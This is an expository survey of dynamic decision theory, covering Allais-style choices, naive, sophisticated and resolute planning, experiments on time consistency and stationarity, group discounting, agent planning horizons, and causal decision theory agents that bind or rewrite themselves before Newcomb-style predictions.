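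Some preferences with this property allow the Allais choices, but the cautious agent's preferences lack it. This agent is indifferent between a certain utility of 100 and an even chance of 50 or 250, which has an average of 150 and a worst case of 50. A fifty-fifty mixture of these options has an average of 125 and a worst case of 50, so the agent values it at only 87.5. Gul and Lantto's condition thus rules out some of the agents that Machina would defend. Among current theories, the one Bottomley and Williamson proposed in 2024 satisfies betweenness, while Lara Buchak's better-known theory of risk does not, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

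### What stays the same over time

Neither Hammond's rule nor Machina's mentions dates. If the cautious agent goes through the whole tree in June 2027 and again in June 2028, with the same beliefs and values, it behaves the same way both times, whether it starts afresh at the node or follows Machina. So both versions of the agent follow a time-invariant rule, provided that "the same options" means the same tree from the beginning.

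Machina's agent can choose differently between the same future prospects depending on what happened earlier. Offered a certain $1 million or a 10/11 chance of $5 million with no draw beforehand, it takes the million. Offered the same choice after surviving the draw, it gambles. Machina therefore gives up a stronger kind of invariance, on which the verdict depends only on what can still happen. Hammond keeps both this invariance and time consistency, but therefore allows only expected utility. The cautious agent that starts afresh has the stronger invariance but not time consistency.

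Etchart-Vincent points out that in these problems the outcome arrives only at the end, and the length of the wait between nodes makes no difference. Time-invariant preferences, which concern delay, are therefore not at issue.

Hammond's argument has the same structure as Strotz's. Strotz assumes that an agent always discounts from the present and never reverses its plans, and derives exponential discounting. Hammond assumes that an agent always ranks gambles from its present node and makes choices that match its plans, and derives expected utility. Machina's agent corresponds to the one in the previous section that always counted days from 1 June 2027. Both can use almost any formula without reversing a plan, because they keep evaluating from where they started.

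They also share a weakness, because Machina's agent needs to know where its tree begins. At the node in the Allais tree, the lost branch has already fixed the worst case at zero for both options, so the cautious agent chooses by averages alone. If it counted every risk it had run since birth, the outcomes it had escaped would nearly always include a terrible one. As long as no new option could turn out worse than that, it would choose by averages for the rest of its life, just like an expected utility maximizer. If it began a new tree every morning, it would be cautious every morning. Some starting point must therefore have special authority, which conflicts with the third claim about time invariance in the first section, and the agent's formula doesn't specify which starting point to use.

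### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

An agent whose later preferences conflict with its plans can respond in at least three ways, including naive and sophisticated choice. A naive agent does not notice the conflict and does what looks best at each moment. Strotz called such people spendthrifts, as He and Zhou recount in *Who Are I* (2021). A sophisticated agent foresees the conflict and follows Strotz's strategy of choosing the best plan that it will actually carry out.

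McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) added resolute choice, in which the agent adopts the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out even if it later prefers something else. The agent relies on its own resolve rather than an outside constraint, such as the ropes that tied Ulysses to the mast. It often behaves like Machina's agent, but their preferences can differ. Machina's agent wants to gamble when it reaches the node because it still counts the risk it has run, whereas McClennen's may prefer the million at that point and gamble anyway because it planned to.

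The table shows what each way of choosing leads to for Hammond's potential addict and for the cautious agent in the Allais tree.

| Way of choosing | Potential addict | Cautious agent | Score before the draw of what it will do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Starts, meaning to stop, and becomes an addict | Plans to gamble, then takes the million | 5.5 |
| Sophisticated | Never starts | Expects to take the million, and takes it | 5.5 |
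| Resolute | Starts, then stops | Plans to gamble, and gambles | 10 |

Naive choice has the most obvious weakness, since the trader can money-pump anyone who chooses this way. A sophisticated agent turns down the first exchange because it foresees the second and knows it would end up with its original prize minus the fees.

But a sophisticated agent can lose money in another way. In the Allais tree, it scores being committed to the gamble at 10 and being free to choose at the node at 5.5, because it knows it would take the million there. It will therefore pay a sum worth up to 4.5 units of utility to have the million removed as an option. It then holds a gamble it could have had for free by not taking the million.

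By its own standards, this agent is also worse off if it is told the result of the draw before it chooses, so it will pay not to be told. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Buchak defends such payments by separating the rationality of beliefs from the rationality of actions. That may explain how an agent can avoid evidence without believing anything unreasonable. But it is still odd to pay to avoid information when the only danger in having it is what one would choose next.

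Foresight does not always help with delayed rewards either. He and Zhou cite work by O'Donoghue and Rabin in which a sophisticated agent takes a reward too early and does worse in the long run than a naive one. Suppose a bottle of wine will give its owner 10, 16, 26 or 42 units of pleasure if opened this year or one, two or three years from now, and the owner always halves the value of any pleasure that is not immediate. A naive owner plans to wait for the 42, which counts as 21, and so passes up the 10 and then the 16. In the third year, 26 beats 21, so the owner opens the bottle. A sophisticated owner foresees that choice and knows that waiting in the second year would be worth only half of 26, or 13, so they would open the bottle then for 16. In the first year they therefore compare 10 now with half of 16, or 8, and open the bottle at once. He and Zhou conclude that there is no uniform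 standard by which one type is better than the others.

Resolute choice does best in the table, but it requires the agent at the node to choose an option worth 90.9 when it prefers an available one worth 100. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks what it could mean to choose against one's own preferences. If the agent cares about keeping its resolutions, its valuation of the outcomes should already include that, so it is choosing what it prefers. If it cannot do otherwise at the node, it has no real choice there. This is a serious objection to resoluteness as an account of preference, but it has less force against resoluteness as a policy, since people do finish things they no longer feel like finishing and often have reason to be glad that they can.

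A resolute agent also has some protection against traders if it knows every offer that is coming and always prefers one plan to another when the first turns out better however the draws go. Since it could plan to refuse every offer, it will never adopt a plan that is certain to leave it worse off than refusing them all. The cautious agent has this preference, because a plan that is better in every case has both a higher average and a better worst case. But if the trader's second offer is unexpected, the agent's plan does not cover it, and an agent that then decides afresh will pay.

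### Other ways to reconcile plans and choices

Hammond's conclusion also fails if the agent gives up reduction, the assumption that a draw followed by a second gamble is equivalent to a single gamble with the same overall odds. Faria (2016), in *Time, Hope, and Independence*, defends a model by Kreps and Porteus in which the agent may care about when it learns the result of a gamble, as well as about the result. Someone who enjoys hoping may prefer to find out later. Such an agent does not treat the two gambles as equivalent, but Faria shows that its plans and choices can still agree.

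This seems reasonable for lottery tickets and medical tests, where waiting is part of the experience. It is less convincing as a general defence of the Allais choices, since most people would make them even if both stages took a second. Economic models that treat patience and attitudes to risk as separate traits also face a trade-off. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026), in *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk*, report that, in general, standard models cannot separate the two traits, be time-consistent, and allow an agent not to care when it learns the result, all at once.

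Another response is to describe the outcomes more finely. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million may be worse than just getting nothing, because of the regret. If so, the Allais choices are compatible with expected utility, and the agent can start afresh at every node. This fits Hammond's framework, which requires the description of outcomes to include everything that ought to affect a decision. But if the description can include any feature of the past, no behaviour could violate the theory. The same difficulty arose for discounting, where almost every time-consistent agent counted as an exponential discounter if utility could depend on dates in any way.

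The philosopher Brian Weatherson has more recently defended a narrower requirement, the Single Choice Principle. It applies to trees in which the agent makes only one real choice, like the Allais tree. If it is rational to decide in advance to take an option at that choice, it must be rational to take it on getting there. The principle rests on the idea that "What should I do if I win the draw?" and "I have won the draw, so what should I do?" are the same question. Weatherson argues that the principle rules out the special attitude to risk in Buchak's theory and so reduces it to expected utility theory.

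Resolute choosers and followers of Machina reply that there are two questions, one about the whole gamble, including the chance of losing the draw, and one about what remains of it. Machina's agent seems to satisfy the principle as stated, because it decides in advance to gamble and then does so. To condemn this agent, Weatherson needs the further assumption that only what remains should matter at the node, that is, that the agent should decide afresh. He accepts that breaking the principle need not expose anyone to a sure loss, so the case for it depends on how plausible it is that the two questions are the same.

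Whether a way of scoring gambles is coherent therefore depends on how the agent connects its choices over time. With the same scoring rule, the cautious agent loses money to the trader if it chooses naively, but not if it is resolute and foresees the same offers. Choosing between causal and evidential decision theory does not determine how an agent connects its choices, since followers of either theory could be naive, sophisticated, resolute or updateless.

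Even expected utility maximizers avoid these conflicts only under certain conditions. They stayed consistent in the Allais tree because the chance of reaching the node was fixed at 11%, whatever they planned to do there. If someone could predict an agent's plan and set the odds accordingly, the best plan might include a choice that the agent would reject if it decided afresh at the node.

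## Separating time invariance from time consistency, 2012 to 2018

Strotz and Hammond both assumed that an agent always judges its options from its current position and never wants to abandon its plans. Economists who followed Strotz often left the first assumption unstated, and so mistook evidence about one property of preferences for evidence about another. In a paper submitted in 2012 and published in 2015, Halevy defined the properties separately, proved a simple relation between them, and measured all of them in the same people.

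### Three definitions and a short proof

Let (x, s) be a payment of x dollars on date s, and let ∼ₜ mean that an agent who evaluates two payments on date t is indifferent between them. The letters t and t′ stand for any two dates, and a and b for any two delays. Halevy's definitions are then:

- Stationarity: (x, t + a) ∼ₜ (y, t + b) if and only if (x, t′ + a) ∼ₜ (y, t′ + b).
- Time invariance: (x, t + a) ∼ₜ (y, t + b) if and only if (x, t′ + a) ∼ₜ′ (y, t′ + b).
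- Time consistency: (x, t + a) ∼ₜ (y, t + b) if and only if (x, t + a) ∼ₜ′ (y, t + b).

Stationarity is defined by shifting only the payment dates, time consistency by shifting only the evaluation date, and time invariance by shifting both by the same amount.

To see how the properties are connected, let t be today and t′ a day next year. Three judgments matter:

- Near: how the agent ranks, today, payments that are a and b days away.
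- Far: how the agent ranks, today, the same payments pushed back to next year.
- Later: how the agent ranks next year's payments once next year has come.

An agent is stationary if Near always agrees with Far, time-invariant if Near always agrees with Later, and time-consistent if Far always agrees with Later. Any two of the properties therefore imply the third:

1. If the agent is stationary and time-invariant, Far agrees with Near and Near agrees with Later, so Far agrees with Later.
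2. If the agent is stationary and time-consistent, Near agrees with Far and Far agrees with Later, so Near agrees with Later.
3. If the agent is time-invariant and time-consistent, Near agrees with Later and Later agrees with Far, so Near agrees with Far.

It follows that nobody can violate exactly one of the three.

Step 3 is the core of Strotz's argument, without the discount function. It shows that his conclusion needs both premises. If someone's preferences are not stationary, an economist can infer only that they lack time invariance, time consistency or both. The agent in an earlier section who always counted days from 1 June 2027 lacks stationarity and time invariance, but never reverses a plan.

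Exponential discounting doesn't guarantee that an agent will stick to its plans either. Suppose an agent discounts payments by half for each day of delay throughout 2027, but by only a tenth per day throughout 2028. Its preferences are stationary in both years. In 2027 it prefers $100 on 1 June 2028 to $150 on 2 June, because the extra day's delay halves the value of the $150, making it worth only three-quarters as much as the $100. On 1 June 2028 it values the $150 at $135, so it prefers to wait.

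Schwarz objects that time invariance, defined this way, requires more than that an agent's basic preferences stay the same. The occasional wine drinker from the first section has an unchanging taste for occasional wine, but is time-consistent without being stationary and therefore cannot be time-invariant. Schwarz concludes that the definitions tacitly assume that the value of something on one date does not depend on what happens on other dates, although Halevy had written that his paper imposed no such restriction. If preferences instead range over whole histories, including the past, time invariance and time consistency no longer imply stationarity. The objection matters little when the options are single payments of money.

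### Halevy's experiment

Halevy ran his main experiment in 2010 with first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. They had to attend weekly tutorials anyway, so collecting a later payment required no extra trip.

Each student completed lists of twelve choices. One list offered $100 now or a sum in a week that rose from $99 to $110 in steps of $1. The sum at which a student switched to waiting measured the Near judgment. Another list added four weeks to both dates, and the switch point there measured Far. Four weeks later, the students chose again between $100 now and the same sums in a week, without seeing their old answers, and this switch point measured Later. They also completed matching lists with $10 as the sooner payment and later payments from $9.90 to $11. A student who switched at $104 on all three $100 lists, for example, counted as having all three properties.

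The payments were real, though only a few students in each tutorial received money according to the $100 lists. For the payments in weeks four and five, a coin toss decided whether the old or the new choices counted. This gave students a reason to take both sets of choices seriously, but also a reason to answer the same way twice, so that the toss would not affect their payment. Halevy therefore repeated the experiment in 2013 with a gap of five weeks. This time he told students in advance only that there would be a second part, and paid them for the later dates according to their later choices alone.

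Halevy removed students who missed the second part or whose answers had no usable switching point, which left 117 in the main experiment and 59 in the repeat. The table shows how they divided on the $100 lists.

| Properties satisfied | An agent of this kind | Main experiment | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Exponential discounter with a steady rate | 41 (35%) | 22 (37%) |
| Only time invariance | Hyperbolic discounter | 12 (10%) | 6 (10%) |
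| Only stationarity | Exponential discounter whose rate changes | 25 (21%) | 12 (20%) |
| Only time consistency | Agent who counts from 1 June | 15 (13%) | 3 (5%) |
| None | | 24 (21%) | 16 (27%) |

About 48% of students in the main experiment and 42% in the repeat were time-consistent. The shares rise to 60% and 56% if one ignores differences of $1, which could arise by chance because a student who is indifferent at the switching point might switch one line earlier or later. Students in the repeat had no coin to hedge against, so hedging probably does not explain the consistency in the main experiment.

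Hyperbolic discounters, who have dominated the literature since Strotz, were rare. Of the 12 students in the main experiment whose preferences were time-invariant but not stationary, only 3 were more impatient about immediate payments than about delayed ones. In the repeat experiment, 5 of the 6 such students were.

An experimenter who ran only the first session and used stationarity to judge time consistency would have misjudged 40 of the 117 students. Twenty-five gave stationary answers but later changed their minds, and 15 gave non-stationary answers and kept to them. In the repeat, the same method would have misjudged 15 of 59.

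The averages are also evidence against time invariance. In the main experiment, the average switching point was $103.68 for Near, $104.21 for Far and $104.92 for Later. The gap between Near and Later is statistically significant (p = 0.0004), while the other two gaps narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold. In the repeat, too, only the gap between Near and Later is significant (p = 0.02). For the $10 lists, Halevy could reject both time invariance and time consistency in the main experiment, but could reject none of the three properties in the repeat.

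Students with time-invariant choices were much more likely than the others to be time-consistent (79% against 10% in the repeat). The link between stationarity and time consistency was weaker, and it was not significant among the 43 students who took the main experiment first. Attitudes to time may not fully explain these links, because a student who gives steady answers to any question will satisfy all three conditions.

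Halevy suggests two reasons why preferences might vary, one of which is the need for cash. In the main experiment, 25 students took every immediate $100 on the Near or the Later list, even when they could have had $110 a week later. Only 4 of them were time-invariant, and the other 21 made up about a third of everyone who violated time invariance.

The other reason is doubt about being paid. A student who doesn't yet trust the experimenter may be time-consistent without being stationary, like the agent in an earlier section who was unsure whether a payer was solvent. Halevy had run a smaller version with $10 lists in 2009. According to his *Supplement to "Time Consistency"* (2015), 4 of the 28 students in the first group gave time-consistent but non-stationary answers, and none of the 30 in the second did. He thought trust in the experimenters had grown in the meantime.

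A student can follow an invariant rule and still choose differently in week four if running short of cash has changed her needs or learning to trust the experimenter has changed her beliefs. But 15 of the 53 students who gave stationary answers and were not desperate for cash still changed their minds, so these explanations do not cover everyone. These 15 students' choices alone cannot show whether their needs had changed in some less visible way or they had become more or less patient.

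### Later experiments

Few researchers have since measured all three properties in the same people. *Be patient when measuring hyperbolic discounting* (Janssens, Kramer and Swart, 2017) reports a field experiment with 240 participants in rural Nigeria. Each participant divided a gift of ten vouchers between an earlier date and a later one, when the vouchers would be worth more. They first divided the vouchers between tomorrow and one month away, then between two and three months away. Two months later, they divided the vouchers between the second pair of dates again.

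Of the participants, 43.4% violated time consistency, but only 24.2% violated both time consistency and stationarity, as a hyperbolic discounter would. Many of those who violated both appeared biased towards the present in one answer and towards the future in the other, which hyperbolic discounting cannot explain. Participants whose choices were stationary but time-inconsistent had less access to informal credit than the others and lost more wealth over the period. This supports Halevy's suggestion about cash with direct evidence on people's finances, which he did not have.

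Harrison, Lau and Yoo (2024), in *Constant Discounting, Temporal Instability, and Dynamic Inconsistency in Denmark*, reached a similar result with a Danish national sample. They interviewed 413 adults in the autumn of 2009 and 182 of them again in 2010. Participants chose between sums such as 3,000 kroner now and 3,300 in a year. They also chose between lotteries, so that the researchers could separate impatience from the declining value of extra money. The researchers corrected for bias from who agreed to take part and who returned.

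In 2009 the estimated average discount rate was 10.9% a year, with no extra weight on the present, so discounting in the population was close to exponential. By 2010 the rate had fallen to 7.5%, with a slight bias towards the present. Harrison and colleagues reject both time invariance and time consistency for the population. People who looked like exponential discounters in 2009 would not have kept to all the plans they made then, because their discounting changed.

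Other evidence is mixed. In *Dynamic Consistency in Denmark*, Harrison, Lau and Rutstrom (2005) questioned 253 Danes in 2003, revisited 97 of them by late 2004, and found support for time consistency. The difference may come partly from method, since the later team's results depended on how it modelled risk attitudes and dropouts. Janssens and colleagues mention work by Meier and Sprenger in which changes in people's discounting looked like random noise. In *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time*, Wiegand (2026) measured people's discounting repeatedly and found systematic variation within individuals.

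Experimenters therefore cannot take time-invariant preferences for granted. The results are weaker evidence about what rationality requires, because experimenters could not hold participants' needs and beliefs fixed in any of these studies, whereas the example of the repeated offer of $100 or $110 assumes that they are fixed.

### Groups with different discount rates

A group can also have time invariance without time consistency, or the reverse, even when each member has both. Families, business partners and countries must each choose one plan for people who are not equally patient. Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv had argued that any such group must be time-inconsistent unless one member dictates. Millner and Heal reply that they assumed time invariance in this argument. Jackson and Yariv had shown that the group's preferences cannot be stationary. By Halevy's result, the group must then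 lack time invariance or time consistency, but it can still have one of them.

Suppose two people share everything they consume. Both discount exponentially, but the patient one multiplies utility by 0.9 for each period of delay and the impatient one by 0.5. The group adds their discounted utilities and at first gives each person a weight of one half. The group's weight on utility one period away is then (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7, and its weight on utility two periods away is (0.81 + 0.25)/2 = 0.53.

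Now suppose the group must choose between 100 units of utility for each member in period 1 and 140 units for each in period 2. In period 0, the options score 0.7 × 100 = 70 and 0.53 × 140 = 74.2, so the group plans to wait. If the weights are still equal in period 1, the options score 100 and 0.7 × 140 = 98, so the group takes the 100 units instead, although neither member's preference has changed.

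To prevent this, the group must change the weights. From period 0, a unit of utility in period 1 counts for 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 if it goes to the patient member and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if it goes to the impatient one. The group has to keep this ratio when period 1 arrives, so the patient member's weight becomes 0.45/(0.45 + 0.25), or about 64%. In general, if member i starts with weight wᵢ and has discount factor βᵢ, the weight in period τ must be

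wᵢβᵢ^τ / (sum of wⱼβⱼ^τ over all members j).

With the new weights, the group's discount factor in period 1 is 0.64 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.5, or about 0.76. The 140 units now score 106, and the group waits as planned. After five periods the patient member has 95% of the weight.

This group is time-consistent but not time-invariant. In period 0 it would choose 100 units immediately over 140 a period later, since 0.7 × 140 is only 98, but in period 1 it would wait for the 140. Millner and Heal prove that this conflict is general. If at least two members with different discount factors have positive weight, a group that adds up discounted utilities is time-consistent only if the weights follow the formula, and time-invariant only if they never change.

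The result depends on adding up utilities. *Monotone Additive Statistics* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) shows that a group without a dictator can have stationary preferences and respect unanimous agreement if its options are single payments and it need not maximize expected discounted utility. For payments on known dates, the group could multiply its members' valuations instead of adding them. In the example, this gives a constant discount factor of √(0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.67.

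Applying that factor to whole streams of consumption can make the group refuse a change that both members want. Suppose a change adds 43 units of utility for each member now, removes 134 next period and adds 100 the period after. The patient member values it at 43 − 120.6 + 81 = 3.4 and the impatient one at 43 − 67 + 25 = 1, but at the group's factor it is worth about −1.9.

Millner and Heal also reinterpret the evidence on groups. In a laboratory study by Jackson and Yariv, people chose on behalf of a group between 105 now and 160 next period, and between 105 next period and 160 the period after. Almost everyone violated stationarity, and Jackson and Yariv concluded that the choices were time-inconsistent. But nobody chose again later, so the study did not test time consistency. In a study of household spending, Adams and colleagues rejected a model with one fixed discount factor per household,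 but found that a model with different discount factors and shifting weights fitted well. They took this as a source of inconsistency, although these shifting weights make a household time-consistent.

### Whether a group ought to be time-invariant

People's choices don't show whether a group should give up time invariance or time consistency, because each member has both properties. Millner and Heal argue against time invariance with a story about identical twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune on their sixtieth birthday. Ada is impatient and Bertha is patient. Time-consistent and time-invariant planners would both give each sister half. The time-consistent planner never revisits the split, but the time-invariant planner comes back ten years later, when Ada has spent most of her share and Bertha has saved much of hers. To this planner, nothing relevant has changed except the sisters'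 age, so the planner takes money from Bertha and gives it to Ada to make their holdings equal again.

Most people would find this unfair to Bertha. Millner and Heal explain why by measuring each sister's welfare as her total discounted utility since the inheritance. A planner can then give the two totals equal weight forever and still be time-consistent. Ada's later enjoyment counts for less because she discounts it heavily in her own total. Alcalá (2018), in *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, adds that the shifting weights also arise when people with different discount factors pool their savings and choose an efficient plan, even if nobody imposes the weights for the sake of consistency.

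The twins case is persuasive partly because Ada has already had her money. In the two-person example, both members consume the same amounts in every period, yet after five periods the impatient member has 5% of the say. The only justification is that this member cared little about period 5 in period 0, and someone now living in period 5 might reasonably reject that.

The time-consistent planner also needs a starting date. Millner and Heal acknowledge this and regard the date of the inheritance as a natural choice. For a couple who merged their finances gradually, no date is an obvious choice, and different dates lead to different weights today. A group that avoids reversals this way therefore treats one date as special, which conflicts with the third claim about time invariance in the first section.

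Millner and Heal find time invariance more plausible when the people in charge change. In their example, a country discovers oil that will last for generations. Some citizens in each generation care a great deal about their descendants and others very little, and the people alive at the time decide how much to extract. If every generation has the same mix of opinions and settles its disputes in the same way, the country will behave like a time-invariant group and may keep overturning its plans. Millner and Heal offer this as a prediction about politics and do not defend the country's choices. The ideal they describe would count the lifetime welfare of everyone, born and unborn. It would be time-consistent, but the living would have to set aside their own views about how much future people matter.

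### Agents that plan over a horizon

Computer scientists face the same choice when they design an agent that acts step by step and collects rewards, because they must decide how far ahead it looks. With a sliding horizon of H steps, the agent always counts only the rewards from the current step and the next H − 1 steps. With a fixed lifetime, it counts every reward up to some final step m.

*Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) shows how badly a sliding horizon can fail. Suppose an agent can stop at any step and collect a single reward, which is 1/2 at step one, 2/3 at step two, 3/4 at step three and so on. An agent with a horizon of two steps compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, and decides to wait one step and then stop. At step two it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again. It never stops, so it gets nothing. Its preferences are time-invariant, since it looks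 ahead in the same way at every step.

An agent with a lifetime of ten steps plans from the start to stop at step ten, and collects 10/11. It is time-consistent but not time-invariant. If it can take one unit of reward now or two at the next step, it waits at step one but takes the single unit at step ten, because it does not care about step eleven. An exponential discounter with a factor of 0.9 is both time-consistent and time-invariant. From step one, it values stopping at steps one to four at about 0.50, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.58, so it plans to stop at step three and later follows that plan.

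Lattimore and Hutter give an exact condition for consistency. Let dₖ(t) be the weight that the agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. The agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a number αₖ such that

dₖ(t) = αₖ · d₁(t) for every t ≥ k.

In other words, each later schedule of weights must be a rescaled copy of what remains of the first. Rescaling never changes a choice, but any other change can. Suppose the agent at step one gives step five a weight of 0.4 and step six a weight of 0.2. It is then indifferent between a reward of 0.5 at step five and a reward of 1 at step six. If the agent at step five weighted the two steps in a different ratio, it would prefer one of these rewards, and for some slightly different rewards it would reverse the choice it had planned at step one.

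With a horizon of two, the schedule at step one is 1, 1, 0, 0, …, so the weights from step two onwards are 1, 0, 0, …. At step two, the agent instead uses 1, 1, 0, …, which is not a multiple of those earlier weights, so it fails the test. A fixed lifetime passes because the weight on each step never changes. If the schedule must also depend only on the delay, Strotz's result follows.

Drouhin's later condition for stable plans has the same form, since αₖ depends only on the date of the decision and d₁(t) only on the date of the reward. Millner and Heal's group with shifting weights also satisfies this condition. In period 0, the group weights periods 1 and 2 at 0.7 and 0.53. In period 1, it weights them at 1 and about 0.76, which are the period 0 values divided by 0.7.

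Lattimore and Hutter prove that if an agent's schedule changes only slightly from step to step, the loss, judged from the first step, is also small. Small departures from the condition, such as rounding errors in an exponential discounter, therefore do little harm. Many game-playing programs use a sliding horizon, searching a fixed number of moves ahead, and rarely get into serious trouble. Lattimore and Hutter suggest this is because few games reward endless delay as their example does.

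An agent with a sliding horizon can also protect itself by predicting its own later choices, as the sophisticated agents in the previous section did. In the stopping problem, one stable plan is to stop at the first even-numbered step. The agent has good reason to stop at step two because it would not stop at step three, and the reward at step four lies beyond its horizon. This plan yields 2/3. Stopping at the first odd-numbered step is equally stable but yields only 1/2, so foresight alone does not determine what the agent should do. Lattimore and Hutter regard this as another reason to use consistent schedules from the beginning.

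One drawback of a fixed lifetime is that the designer must know it in advance. The end date need not have a special role in the agent's preferences, however, because it can come from the agent's beliefs instead. Lattimore and Hutter mention a proposal by Shane Legg and Hutter to drop discounting, so that any reason to hurry comes from the environment. An agent that weights all rewards equally and believes they will stop after step ten makes the same choices as the agent with a ten-step lifetime. Its preferences are time-invariant, stationary and time-consistent. At step ten it takes the single unit only because it believes that no reward will come at step eleven.

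Either kind of horizon can be paired with different decision theories. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) extends CDT and EDT from single choices to sequences of actions. It gives agents a fixed lifetime under both theories to avoid the changes of plan that a sliding horizon can cause. This prevents only the changes that come from discounting. An agent can also change its plan because its decision theory evaluates an act differently before and after someone predicts it.

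## Causal decision theory and the date of a prediction, 2004 to 2019

An agent that follows CDT and expects to face Newcomb's problem tomorrow would pay someone today to make it take only one box. Once the predictor has made the forecast, the same agent would pay to be free to take both boxes.

Suppose the predictor will scan the agent's brain tonight and is right 99% of the time. The agent can still influence what the scan shows, so by causal decision theory, becoming a one-boxer is worth $990,000 and remaining a two-boxer is worth $11,000. The agent would therefore pay up to $979,000 to guarantee that it will take one box. After the scan, the causal argument for taking both boxes applies again, and the agent would pay up to $1,000 to be free to take both.

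Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an article on a reference site that argues for a rival to CDT, turns this into a story about a gunman. The agent pays $100 to hire a gunman who will shoot it unless it leaves the $1,000 behind. After the prediction, someone unexpectedly offers to send the gunman away for another $100. The agent accepts, even if it believes that the predictor foresaw this and left the opaque box empty. It then collects $1,000, having spent $200. It would have been $200 better off if it had never hired the gunman, and would probably have ended up with $999,900 if it had kept the gunman.

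### Binding

In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2003, published in *Mind* in 2004), Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne use "binding" to mean an irrevocable commitment to a future course of action. They deal mainly with infinite series of choices. In one, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve faster and faster, so that he gets through them all. If she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden.

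Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, assigns utilities to the case. The first piece is worth half a unit, the second a quarter, and so on, while leaving Eden lowers her utility by ten units. Whatever Eve does about the other pieces, she is slightly better off taking any given piece, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself at the start to stop after a hundred pieces, she would get nearly all of the apple and stay in Eden.

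Arntzenius and colleagues hold that an Eve who cannot bind herself makes no mistake, because people make decisions one at a time, and if each decision is rational, decision theory gives no further grounds for criticism. She suffers because she lacks a useful ability, much as causal decision theorists say that two-boxers suffer because the predictor rewards irrationality.

Schwarz argues in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* that an agent that knows what is coming should bind itself to taking one box before the prediction, if it can. It will later take one box without deciding to, because binding has made it an automaton that carries out an earlier plan. Schwarz can therefore say that a rational agent may end up one-boxing even though nobody can rationally decide to one-box. This differs from McClennen's resolute choice, in which the agent still has both options and sticks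 to its plan by resolve.

Meacham objects to using binding as a defence of CDT. The defence assumes that a bad result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. But an Eve who can bind herself has more options, so she faces a different case, and showing that a theory's advice would be fine in one case does not defend it in another. Some rules would also help an Eve who cannot bind herself, such as the rule of always doing what one would have wanted to bind oneself to do. The defence would work only if no rule could help her.

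A CDT agent may also have no chance to bind itself before the prediction is made. Meacham imagines a predictor who makes the prediction before the agent is born. Nothing the agent does can influence that prediction, so a CDT agent has no reason to bind itself to taking only one box, however early it gets the chance. It takes both boxes and probably gets $1,000.

### Rewriting oneself at 7am

Arbital also describes a more thorough kind of binding. An artificial agent that follows CDT gains the power to rewrite its own decision algorithm at 7am, and will face Newcomb's problem at 9am. What it writes depends on when the predictor scans it:

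- If the scan is at 8am, the rewriting affects what the predictor finds, so the agent makes itself a one-boxer, for the same reason that it would hire the gunman.
- If the scan was at 6am, the rewriting cannot affect the forecast. By the agent's causal standards, a two-boxing algorithm is then worth $1,000 more than a one-boxing one, so it makes itself a two-boxer.

The agent averages $990,000 if the scan is at 8am but only $11,000 if it is at 6am. The predictor is nevertheless equally reliable in both cases, because even at 6am it can foresee the rewriting.

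The same thing happens when the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a selfish clone of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If the cloning happens at 8am, both players will run whatever the agent wrote at 7am, so the agent chooses between 2 and 1 and writes "cooperate". If the cloning happened at 6am, the agent cannot influence the clone. If the clone cooperates with probability q, cooperating is worth 2q and defecting is worth 2q + 1, so the agent writes "defect". The clone gains the same power at 7am and reasons the same way, so both get 1.

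Soares and Fallenstein (2014) make a similar point about programmers in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. If a programmer can change an agent's code after it has been copied, CDT correctly implies that they should make the agent defect. But a programmer writing an algorithm that will later play against its own copy should not make it follow CDT. Cooperators can do better even when the copy is imperfect. Against an opponent that makes the same choice 90% of the time, they average 1.8, while defectors average 1.2.

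The algorithm that a CDT agent would rewrite itself to run is CDT's successor, called "Son-of-CDT" in much of the literature. Arbital describes it as logical decision theory for correlations formed after 7am and CDT for those formed earlier. Agents that follow logical decision theory, the family that includes timeless and functional decision theory, choose as if they were setting their algorithm's output everywhere it is computed. They one-box whether the scan was at 6am or 8am, and they cooperate with both clones. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, a CDT agent would also write the successor into any new agent that it expected to face Newcomb's problem.

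The successor can lose money because of its cut-off. In a case from Soares and Fallenstein, a researcher who can predict an agent perfectly from its source code threatens to release a computer virus. The virus will cost the agent at least $150 million unless it pays $100 million, and the researcher will use it only if the agent is going to pay. If the researcher reads the code after 7am, the agent does best to write a policy of refusing, and the researcher makes no threat. If the researcher copied the code at 6am, the agent treats the forecast as settled and writes a policy of paying, because losing $100 million is better than losing at least $150 million. The researcher foresees this and collects the money.

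### Causal dependence rather than the clock

Contributors to LessWrong have disagreed about what the successor would be like. A CDT agent does not count a million dollars from an old forecast as an effect of its choice, so it expects a successor that one-boxes in the 6am case to give up $1,000 for nothing. One contributor nevertheless argued that a CDT agent that wants to make as many paperclips as possible would hand over to an agent that fully follows logical decision theory, since such an agent gains more resources even when the forecast is old. The contributor had assumed that creating a successor would lead the predictor to revise its forecast, and later conceded that this is true only in particular problems.

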